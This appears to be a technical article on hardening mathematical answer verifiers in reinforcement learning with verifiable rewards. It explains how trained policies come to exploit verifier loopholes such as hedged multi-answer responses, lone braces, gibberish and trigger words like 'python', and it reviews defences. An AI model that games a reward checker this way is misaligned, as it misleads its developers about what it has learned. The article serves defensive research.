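# Hardening Mathematical Answer Verifiers Against Exploitation During Reinforcement Learning

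## How does an answer verifier set rewards, and how does a model learn to exploit it?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a machine can check. The model writes several responses to a problem, an automatic verifier compares each response's final answer with a stored reference answer, and training makes the accepted responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. In mathematics the verifier usually checks only the final answer, so the reasoning before it does not directly affect the reward. The model being trained is called the policy, and each complete response it generates is called a rollout.

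According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, the name RLVR came from the Tülu 3 training recipe, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular. Part of the appeal was that hand-written rules seemed hard to cheat. But rule-based verifiers accept some answers they should reject, and training reinforces those answers too. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which required the final answer in a box so that rules could check it, was therefore too confident in describing this kind of validation as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

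### One problem through the loop

One problem in the training dataset *e3 math easy* is to find the logarithm of 9 to the base 1/3. The prompt includes instructions to think step by step and to put the final answer within `\boxed{}`. The dataset also contains the reference answer, "-2", which is correct because 1/3 raised to the power −2 is 9.

Suppose the policy generates eight rollouts for this prompt. A correct one ends in `\boxed{-2}`, one with a sign slip ends in `\boxed{2}`, and another ends in `\boxed{2 \text{ or } -2}`. The last is a hedged answer, which offers several candidates so that one of them may match. It is wrong because the logarithm has a single value and the response does not commit to it. Whether it earns a reward depends on how the verifier parses it. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) describes a verifier as a program that extracts text, normalises it and compares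 it with the reference, and points out that each step can fail.

Answer extraction finds the final answer in the response. The sample code in NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing verifiers, searches for the last `\boxed{`, which skips intermediate results in earlier boxes, and counts braces until the box closes. The verifier in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier*, adapted from a training recipe called DAPO, keeps only the last 300 characters of the response. By default, it takes whatever follows the last "Answer:", so a response with a correct box but no "Answer:" scores zero.

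Normalisation then removes differences in how the same answer is written. The record for the logarithm problem lists 23 answers of "-2" and one of "-\ 2", which contains a LaTeX spacing command, and all 24 passed. The DAPO verifier deletes that spacing command, along with ordinary spaces, dollar signs and a list of words such as "hours" and "degrees". It also discards everything before the last equals sign, so "x = -2" becomes "-2".

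The equivalence check then decides whether the extracted answer equals the reference. The DAPO verifier tests whether the two strings are identical, so it rejects "1/2" when the reference is "0.5". Comparing numbers does not always help. NVIDIA's sample code for numeric answers converts both answers with Python's `float` function, which cannot parse "1/2", so the code reports a mismatch unless an earlier step has turned the fraction into a decimal. A symbolic check accepts the pair because it parses both answers as mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal.

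Whether a hedged answer such as "2 or -2" earns a reward also depends on the check. The DAPO verifier reduces it to the string "2or-2", which does not match "-2", so the reward is 0. NVIDIA's guide also shows an optional symbolic check that takes every expression the parser found in the response and passes the answer if any of them matches the reference. If the parser returns both 2 and −2, the reward is 1. Accepting any match is useful because a parser may read a single answer in more than one way, but it also rewards a policy for listing candidates. NVIDIA recommends that developers test responses with multiple final-answer markers.

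### Counting the errors

The accepted hedge is a false positive, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The rejected "1/2" is a false negative, a correct answer that the verifier rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Here are invented counts for 1,000 responses:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
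|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 344 | 56 | 400 |
| Wrong answers | 3 | 597 | 600 |

The false-negative rate is 56 out of 400, or 14%, and the false-positive rate is 3 out of 600, or 0.5%. Recall, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, is 344 out of 400, or 86%. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 344 out of 347, or 99.1%. These proportions are realistic. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based verifiers and found precision above 99% and an average recall of 86%.

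A verifier with 99% precision can still be unsafe, because precision depends on how often the policy is right as well as on the verifier. Suppose the verifier has the same error rates as in the table and checks 1,000 responses to problems so hard that only ten responses are correct. It accepts about nine of the ten correct responses and about five of the 990 wrong ones, so more than a third of the rewards go to wrong answers. The error rates themselves will also change if the policy learns to write more of the wrong answers that pass.

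### From reward to update

The training algorithm turns rewards into changes in the policy. The usual one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores each rollout against the other rollouts to the same problem. The score is the advantage:

advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of its group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

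A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in its rollout, and a negative one lowers it. The size of the advantage sets the rollout's weight in the update.

With rewards of 0 and 1, a rollout's advantage depends only on its verdict and on p, the share of the group that the verifier accepts. The mean reward is p, and the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which equals p(1 − p). *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the resulting advantages, which are √((1 − p)/p) for an accepted rollout and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a rejected one.

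Now suppose that all eight rollouts to the logarithm problem are wrong. Seven each give a single wrong number, and the verifier rejects them. The eighth is the hedge, and the verifier accepts it by mistake. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The hedge gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65. Each of the other seven gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, or about −0.38.

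If the verifier had also rejected the hedge, all eight rewards would have been 0, equal to the group mean, and the group would have contributed nothing to the update. The group's whole contribution therefore comes from one mistaken verdict, which pushes the policy strongly towards the hedge and more weakly away from each of the seven responses that committed to one answer.

The exact figures depend on the software. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained with groups of eight and used the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight and gives a lone accepted rollout +2.47. Group size matters more. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) calculate that a lone accepted rollout in a group of sixteen gets about +3.87. These values are large because accepted rollouts are rare in the group. If the verifier accepts four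 rollouts out of eight, each gets only +1, and if it accepts seven, each gets +0.38.

On a hard problem, this weighting is useful when the lone success is real, because the algorithm learns a lot from a rare piece of good reasoning. Wang and colleagues object that a lucky guess gets the same weight. They mean guesses that match the reference answer, but the arithmetic is identical for a false positive. GRPO's clipping offers little protection, because it limits the ratio between a token's new and old probability and, as Wang and colleagues note, doesn't change the size of the advantage.

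Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved that under idealised conditions, repeated GRPO updates make the policy more likely to succeed than the reference model, where success means receiving a reward of 1. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

### How repeated reward builds an exploit

A single update changes the policy only slightly, so the hedge becomes frequent only after the policy has produced it and the verifier has accepted it many times. This requires no intention to cheat and no access to the verifier's code, because the reward alone provides information about which responses pass.

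Lyu and colleagues define the exposure of a pattern as the number of rollouts in a training step, times the share of rollouts that show the pattern, times the share of those that the verifier accepts. If a step has 256 rollouts, the policy hedges in 2% of them, and the verifier accepts 60% of the hedges, the exposure is about three rewarded hedges per step.

The experiments trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems with integer answers, using language models as verifiers. A separate rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were correct. The exploits were degenerate strings such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". In the main runs, each pattern that took hold had first received between 234 and 804 rewards. If hedges behaved the same way, at three rewards per step they would reach that range after roughly 80 to 270 steps. They would probably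 reach it sooner, since every reward makes the next hedge a little more likely. In these runs, the patterns that took hold received rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial exposure.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. This may be because, as in the eight-rollout example, an accepted exploit receives a larger advantage when few other answers in its group are correct. Lyu and colleagues calculate that the advantage was about 2.6 times what it would have been on easy problems.

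However, only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses contained any of the fourteen patterns under study. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on examples, and control runs without planted examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps. A false positive in a verifier is therefore dangerous only if it is exploitable, meaning that the policy produces it often enough for training to reinforce it. Hedging was not among the fourteen patterns, but it is probably more common before training than a lone brace, because ordinary mathematical writing often lists solutions.

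The policy may also learn a broader behavior than the verifier's defect requires. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added a deliberate defect to an accurate verifier for decimal sums, so that any response containing a certain keyword earned the reward. When the keyword was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word and mostly went on to reason correctly. When it was "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output, and performance on the sums fell to nearly zero. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which is 79.637, one such response gave −33.0534. The policy only had to repeat whatever earned the reward, and the word "python" appeared in code-like text.

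The same study shows that a verifier's error rate can change greatly during training even when its rule stays the same. In another version, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, and its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 because nearly all of the policy's remaining wrong answers had become the kind that the rule accepts. A verifier that errs at random keeps a steady error rate because its errors have no pattern for the policy to exploit. Once nearly every rollout passes, the learning signal also fades. Eight accepted hedges all get an advantage of zero, just as eight rejected answers do, so the reward doesn't push the policy back towards giving a single answer.

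This looks like progress if one watches only the training reward, which comes from the verifier in use. Researchers therefore compare it with an oracle reward, which a more trusted check gives to the same responses. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as their oracle. In a run with a verifier they had fine-tuned themselves, the training reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations, and the oracle reward then fell steeply. The policy had learned to pass the verifier by outputting a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish.

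### Five countermeasures

Developers can intervene at several points in this loop. They can give credit only to responses with exactly one final answer in the required place, which should stop the hedge before the equivalence check. They can also discourage hedging by setting the reward for missing, malformed or multiple answers below the reward for an ordinary wrong answer. A language model can recheck responses that the rules reject, which can recover a correct "1/2" but can also accept wrong answers that the rules rejected. Developers can collect wrong answers that the verifier accepted and retrain it to reject them. During training, they can watch for newly learned exploits, for instance by comparing the training reward with an oracle reward, and then stop the run or repair the verifier.

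A countermeasure should stop the verifier from accepting wrong answers while rejecting as few correct ones as possible. A verifier that rejects everything has no false positives, but the policy cannot learn from it. The countermeasure should also keep working as training continues, because the policy may find another gap in the repaired verifier. There is little evidence on how long countermeasures last. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

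## Which verifier errors can ruin a training run?

Developers cannot remove every verifier error, so they need to know which ones do the most damage. A verifier's error rate is a poor predictor of that damage. Egashira and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with a verifier that randomly accepted half of all wrong answers, and the model still learned to solve 82% of test problems. When the verifier instead accepted any response containing the word "python", the trained model solved only 0.6% of them.

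The first verifier's errors were random and the second's were systematic. A random error depends only on whether the answer is correct, so every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. A systematic error depends on some property of the response or the problem, such as a keyword, a format or the size of the mistake. A policy can learn to produce more responses with that property, but it can't learn to exploit random errors. Rule-based verifiers give the same response the same verdict every time, so nearly all of their errors are systematic. Most of the theory concerns random errors, though, and it shows how high an error rate training can tolerate when there is nothing to exploit.

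### How much learning survives random errors

Write FPR for the false-positive rate and FNR for the false-negative rate. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FNR, and a wrong answer earns it with probability FPR. The difference between their average rewards is

J = 1 − FNR − FPR

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes answers at random, and negative if wrong answers pass more often than correct ones.

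GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of responses that the verifier accepts. The average advantage of a correct answer therefore exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ.

The invented verifier from the previous section has an FNR of 14% and an FPR of 0.5%, so its J is 0.855. It accepted 347 of 1,000 responses, so σ is 0.476 and the gap is 1.80. A perfect verifier would have accepted the 400 correct responses, for a gap of 2.04, so the invented verifier retains 88% of the learning signal. If its FPR rose to 50%, J would fall to 0.36 and the gap to 0.75, or 37% of the original signal.

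Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to model how training proceeds. If p is the share of wrong responses to a problem and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest version of the model p changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. Wrong answers become rarer when J is positive and more common when it is negative. When J is zero, the policy drifts. As long as J stays positive, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. At a J of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as it would with an error-free verifier.

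An important exception is training with a KL penalty, which many recipes add to discourage the policy from moving far from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty the share of wrong answers settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training alone may not close the gap.

They tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipping the unit-test verdicts at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before this training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

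| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning turned into unlearning close to J = 0, as the model predicts. Accuracy was still rising when the runs ended, so they don't show that noisy training eventually catches up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* gives some reason to doubt that it does. In its experiments with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, generating many more rollouts per problem did not close the accuracy gap caused by the noise.

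Judging by the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives seem to do more harm than false negatives at equal J. The size of σ early in training explains this better than the late-training speeds that Rad and colleagues connect it to, because their model predicts that wrong answers will eventually disappear faster without false negatives. For a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the verifier with 70% false negatives accepts 3.8% of responses, which makes σ 0.19 and the gap 1.56. The verifier with 70% false positives accepts 74%, which makes σ 0.44 and the gap 0.68. These figures assume large groups. In the groups of eight that Rad and colleagues used, the gaps average about 0.75 and 0.60, because almost three-quarters of the groups under the first verifier contain no accepted response and provide no training signal.

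By the same formula, random false negatives do more harm than random false positives once the policy solves most problems. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy reached 80% or more under random errors, OLMo3-7B ended at 87.4% with 50% false positives and at 80.0% with 50% false negatives. Qwen3-1.7B-Base showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, with 82.2% under false positives and 84.1% under false negatives. The stronger reason to worry about false positives is that a policy can learn to produce them.

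### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues studied learnable verifier errors on decimal sums because they could always tell whether a response was correct. The sums had three to six terms and came from the problem generator Reasoning Gym. The researchers trained two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. With an accurate verifier, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

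They then added one kind of error at a time. The table shows how often each trained model was right on a single attempt at each of 500 fresh problems.

| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use the LaTeX marker `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
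| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, the oracle reward lags behind that of clean training but ends up at a similar level. OLMo with 50% random false negatives fits this category only loosely, since it was still 13 points below clean training after 500 steps. In a plateau, the oracle reward rises and then stalls below the clean level, because nearly every rollout passes and the advantages shrink to zero. In a collapse, the oracle reward falls.

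Systematic false negatives mostly caused delays, even in an extreme case. One verifier rejected every response that a language detector classified as English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the detector. Both models then got better at the sums. A policy that works around a false negative must still answer correctly to earn the reward, but an exploitable false positive removes that requirement. False negatives do more harm when the policy can't work around them. For example, if a verifier rejects every answer in one area of mathematics, the policy gets no useful signal there.

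The pattern held across three random seeds and two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. It depended more on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that error did not affect it. But when the verifier accepted approximate answers, this model collapsed at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%, where it reached a plateau. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them provided little training signal for improvement.

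### Why some exploits do more damage

Whether a keyword led to a plateau or a collapse depended on what else the policy wrote with it. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the keyword would get from an accurate verifier. If four responses in a group of eight are correct, an accurate verifier gives each correct response an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A keyword that appears in two correct responses and one wrong one then has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or +0.33. If it appears in one correct response and two wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −0.33.

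They tested the idea on three-word phrases. They sampled 9,216 responses before training, looked for phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them, and ran 51 training runs, each with a verifier that accepted anything containing one chosen phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the results:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
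| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The first two phrases appear in ordinary worked solutions, so rewarding them also rewarded real arithmetic, and training reached a plateau. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt over and over without ever giving an answer. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and the policy dropped it. Correct solutions without the phrase probably earned so many more rewards that they became common first.

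How reliably an exploit passes also matters. When the verifier accepted "python" responses 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the error, and learning was close to normal. A correct answer always passed, so once the policy could do the sums, doing them earned a higher average reward than writing "python". A defense that blocked the exploit only half the time was therefore enough here, but it may not be enough on problems that the policy can rarely solve.

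The experiments with approximate answers show most clearly why the initial error rate can mislead. Egashira and colleagues first accepted answers within an equal distance above or below the correct value, then accepted only the upper or lower half of that range. The narrower range accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training but led to worse results, especially for OLMo.

A verifier that tolerates errors in only one direction can bias the policy. Suppose the correct answer is 80. A symmetric tolerance accepts anything from 72 to 88, and a one-sided tolerance accepts anything from 80 to 88. Under the symmetric rule, nearly all answers scattered narrowly around 80 pass, and the reward doesn't favor errors in either direction. Under the one-sided rule, answers just below 80 fail but nearly all answers scattered around 84 pass, so training pushes the policy to overestimate. Some real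 verifiers also tolerate numerical errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of mathematics verifiers in which one configuration accepted off-by-one answers whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

### Using a trusted verifier some of the time

If an accurate verifier takes too much compute to run on every step, developers might use it only on some steps. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating between the faulty verifier and the accurate one. Using the accurate verifier once every 10 steps was mostly enough to turn plateaus into delays. The same schedule only slowed the collapse caused by the "python" error, and preventing that collapse required using the accurate verifier every second step.

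Alternating the faulty verifier with an accurate one protected accuracy but did not remove the exploit. In most cases, the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, and the faulty verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1. Once every response contains the trigger, only the steps with the accurate verifier provide a learning signal. If developers later relied on the faulty verifier alone, its reward would still not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

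This protection may be practical if the trusted check runs on 10% of steps, but running it on half of them saves little compared with using it throughout. The experiment also assumed an accurate verifier, which developers may not have for harder mathematics.

### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems from the MBPP dataset, using unit tests as the verifier and randomly inverting some of the results. Average reward late in training was within one percentage point of clean training at a 20% noise rate, about two points lower at 30%, and 8.4 points lower at 40%. The title overstates the evidence, since Plesner and colleagues note that their confidence intervals allow larger losses and that they neither established a general threshold nor modeled persistent errors.

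The noise was also easier to tolerate because Plesner and colleagues inverted the results for a whole group at once, which reverses every advantage in the group. If this happens with probability p, the average update keeps its direction and shrinks to 1 − 2p of its clean size, or 60% when p is 20%. The best validation reward was 0.900 with no noise and 0.891 when they inverted 10% of the groups. It was 0.864 when they instead inverted 10% of the rollouts one by one, though that result comes from only two runs. J is 0.8 in both noisy cases, so it doesn't fully determine the effect of verifier errors, even when they are random.

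Results were worse when Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a real model-based verifier, a language model that predicted whether the code would pass them. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the policy's validation reward peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the rewards from the verifier kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, validation reward peaked at 0.871. The decline with the smaller verifier looks like exploitation, but the researchers ran each verifier only once and did not identify a specific exploit.

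Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the opposite conclusion about mathematics. Earlier work had reported large gains from training on a dataset in which every reference answer was supposedly wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked the dataset and excluded 16.4% of it, mostly because the "wrong" answers were correct. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. On the MATH-500 benchmark, it scored 9 points below the same model trained on correct references and no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. A model trained with random numbers as references did worse than the untrained model.

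Unlike random flips, a wrong reference makes the verifier reject every correct answer and accept one particular wrong answer, so J is negative on that problem every time it comes up. The wrong references were also the model's own earlier mistakes, which the policy was already likely to repeat. Zhu and Kang therefore argue that random flips are a poor model of deterministic verifiers, and found that methods for correcting known error rates did not help. The drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong references to 9.8 points with 100%. Accuracy did not fall to zero, perhaps because a wrong answer learned on one problem is rarely useful on another.

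A persistent false positive can do even less harm than that. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems, using either the original tests, about three per problem, or a larger set of about a hundred. The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, and an audit found that nearly half of the additional accepted programs were wrong. Yet after 400 steps the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points on held-out problems, with an upper bound of 0.75. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and the false positives did not become more common during training.

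Gupta and Joshi argue that separating these kinds of error resolves most of the disagreement. In their account, random errors mostly slow learning, exploitable false positives cause plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that the policy can't trigger either erode accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. The structure of the error determines which of these happens, and its rate determines how severe the effect is. The experiments above fit this account well. Plesner and colleagues mostly studied random errors, Zhu and Kang studied wrong references, and Egashira and colleagues studied errors that the policy could learn to trigger.

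Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped at random, although theory predicts only slower learning at that error rate (J = 0.4). In another study they cover, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, under a fixed training budget and a KL penalty. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. The whole synthesis depends on the distinction between random and systematic errors, which comes from a single controlled study of arithmetic by Egashira and colleagues.

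### What to remove first

Hardening should start with false positives that work on almost any problem, pass nearly every time and don't require the policy to solve anything, because these are the most likely to cause collapse. In a mathematics verifier, they include empty or meaningless responses that a model-based check accepts, and lists of candidate answers that pass if any one matches. They should come first even when they are rare in an initial audit. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even though the false-positive rate was very low at the start of training.

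Tolerances for approximate answers, particularly one-sided tolerances, are the next priority because they can stop progress well short of what the policy could learn. Wrong reference answers are a data-quality problem whose harm grows with their number, so developers can correct them gradually. False negatives are usually the least urgent. Closing an exploit is often worth some false negatives, provided the policy can still earn rewards for correct answers on every kind of problem.

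## What do single-answer and format rules stop?

Lists of candidate answers are among the first exploits to remove, and developers can block most of them before the verifier compares any mathematics. They do this with rules that set which part of a response counts as its answer and what happens if there is more than one. These rules use almost no compute, and many open training recipes include some version of them. However, format rules can fail correct responses and pass wrong ones.

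### Choosing what counts as the answer

The loosest rule accepts a response if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. A worked solution contains many numbers, so one of them may match by accident. *In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument*, a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, measured how often this happens in 500 responses by Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to GSM8K problems. A language-model judge identified each response's real final answer, and 360 of the responses were wrong. The loosest rule accepted 57 of these, a rule that took the last number accepted five, and a rule that read only the answer tags requested in the prompt accepted two. Most of the improvement therefore came from checking only the last number. The tag rule also rejected most of the correct answers, because the untrained model often left the tags out.

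The last number in a response is not always the answer. In the same post's example, a response concludes that someone pays $3 "every 7 days". A marker such as a box or "Answer:" avoids this problem, but developers must then decide what to do when it is missing. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, takes the last box, then falls back on text after "Final answer:" and then "Answer:". Its pattern for boxes doesn't allow braces inside them, so it misses `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`. The code also takes the last box but the first "Final answer:", so a response that corrects itself can pass with one marker and fail with the other. Each fallback accepts some correct responses that would otherwise be rejected, but it also gives the model another way to earn reward, which developers have to test.

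When a response contains several marked answers, the verifier can accept it if any answer matches, check only the first or last, or reject it. Suppose the policy gives one candidate a 60% chance of being right and another 30%. If any match counts, listing both earns the reward 90% of the time, compared with 60% for committing to the better one. If only the last answer counts, listing both earns the reward at most 60% of the time, so hedging has no advantage. Testing one candidate instead of several makes the biggest difference. Rejecting responses with conflicting answers goes further, because hedging then never earns the reward and is worse than committing.

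The same choice arises when a single box contains several values. A verifier that reads only one box, but splits "2, −2" into two values and accepts a match on either, has brought back the any-match rule.

Developers also have to choose a numeric tolerance. The evaluator documented in HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* uses a default relative tolerance of one part in a billion, loosened to one part in a thousand for percentages. An answer of 0.3333 for 1/3 is off by one part in 10,000, so it would fail under the default tolerance and pass under the looser one. Relative tolerances are risky for large integers. At one part in 10,000, a verifier rejects 999 when the answer is 1,000 but accepts 9,999 when the answer is 10,000, which may explain the off-by-one errors in the audit that Gupta and Joshi cite. Integers should match exactly, and a problem with a decimal answer should state how many digits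 are required.

### Six responses under three rules

The table applies three rules to the logarithm problem from earlier, whose reference answer is −2. The "anywhere" rule accepts a response if −2 appears anywhere in it. The "last answer" rule compares the contents of the last box, or the last number if there is no box, with −2 as a single value. The "single answer" rule requires exactly one box containing exactly one value.

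| Response | Correct? | Anywhere | Last answer | Single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: "The answer is `\boxed{-2}`" | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Hedged in prose: "It is 2 or −2" | No | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Two boxes: "`\boxed{2}` or `\boxed{-2}`" | No | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| List in one box: "`\boxed{2, -2}`" | No | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Unmarked: "So the logarithm is −2" | Yes | Accept | Accept | Reject |
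| Self-corrected: "`\boxed{2}`. The sign is wrong, so `\boxed{-2}`" | Yes | Accept | Accept | Reject |

The "anywhere" rule accepts all three hedges, whatever order they list the candidates in. The "last answer" rule accepts two of them only because −2 comes last, and would have rejected both if the policy had written "−2 or 2". The "single answer" rule rejects every hedge, but also two correct responses.

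A policy can learn to avoid both of those false negatives by boxing its answer once, so they should mostly delay learning, like the format errors that Egashira and colleagues studied.

### Telling a hedge from a self-correction

The two-box hedge and the self-correction contain the same boxes in the same order and differ only in the words between them, which hand-written rules can't interpret reliably. Several recipes avoid the problem by ignoring boxes in the reasoning, which reasoning models usually close with a marker before giving a final answer. A policy can then correct any number of mistakes before the marker, as long as it gives only one answer after it.

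*M3OPD-Reasoner* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule when training a model on image and video problems. It counts only boxes after the closing marker and gives no credit for accuracy unless there is exactly one. The closing marker must also appear exactly once, with text on both sides. Meta's *CWM* (2025) used a similar rule for mathematics, counting a response as correct only if it has one closing marker, one box and an answer that matches the reference. *Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from Mistral AI, requires one pair of reasoning markers and a boxed answer in the final section. As described, this rule doesn't limit the number of boxes, so the grading step would still have to handle responses with more than one.

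The limit on closing markers prevents a policy from writing several final sections with a different answer in each. But a response that only repeats the same answer isn't hedging. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes responses with several closing markers, each followed by the same correct answer, and gives them a reduced reward instead of treating them as wrong. A verifier can compare the marked answers and reject the response only if they conflict. This is less strict than counting boxes, but it relies on the equivalence check, which might treat "1/2" and "0.5" as a conflict.

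A response can also have just one box because it reached the length limit. If the policy boxes 2 and is cut off while checking it, the 2 still counts as a single committed answer under a rule that only checks the number of boxes. The recipe in *A-RSI* (2026) penalises responses that reach the limit even when they contain an earlier box.

A rule that allows only one box can reject a correct solution when boxes have another meaning in the problem. In one of HKUST NLP's examples, a box around a number stands for how many divisors it has. The solution contains five boxes, and the last one holds 12. The answer is 6, which the writer left unboxed to avoid confusion. The evaluator finds it by looking for text near the word "answer", but a single-box rule would reject the solution. Developers could remove such problems from the training set or use a different marker for their final answers.

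*Ring-lite* (2025), by contrast, asks for a boxed answer in its prompt but has no separate format reward, because its developers considered the parser in Math-Verify, Hugging Face's open-source answer checker, robust enough. According to the documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Math-Verify*, the checker tries the most specific answer patterns first, starts from the last match of each, and returns the first match that parses. It can therefore return an earlier expression when the final answer doesn't parse.

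That flexibility is useful for evaluation, where the aim is to find the model's answer however it was written, but the default settings may be too lenient for training. For rewards, the documentation recommends giving boxed answers priority and turning off repairs to malformed LaTeX, so that the policy has to write a valid answer.

### Answers with several parts

A ban on lists or on the word "or" would reject some correct answers. For example, the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 has the roots 2 and 3, and "x = 2 or x = 3" is a normal way to write them, although the same wording would be a hedge for the logarithm problem.

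The verifier can tell the two apart by taking the number of expected values from the reference answer. It parses the reference and the response into sets and requires the sets to be equal. For the quadratic, "3, 2" passes, "2" fails because it is incomplete, and "2, 3, 5" fails because it contains an extra value. For the logarithm, "2, −2" fails because the reference has only one value. Listing extra guesses doesn't help under this rule, because one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong.

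Math-Verify can compare sets this way. Its documentation shows it accepting {1, 2, 3, 4} when the reference is the union of {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Multiple-choice questions with several correct options can be graded similarly. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics questions, converts the correct options to standard labels before matching. If the match must be exact, a policy that selects every option earns nothing unless all are correct.

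Comparing answers as sets requires information about the answer's type. If a problem asks for a and then b, the order matters, and an unordered comparison would accept the two values swapped. "(2, 3)" can be a point or an interval, and "±2" is one expression that stands for two values. Storing the type with the reference answer is safer than guessing it from the response.

The prompt should also ask for all the values in one box. Otherwise the policy may write `\boxed{2}` and `\boxed{3}`, and a single-box rule will reject a correct solution. Alternatively, the verifier can collect every box after the reasoning and compare them all with the reference. Two boxes would then pass for the quadratic and fail for the logarithm.

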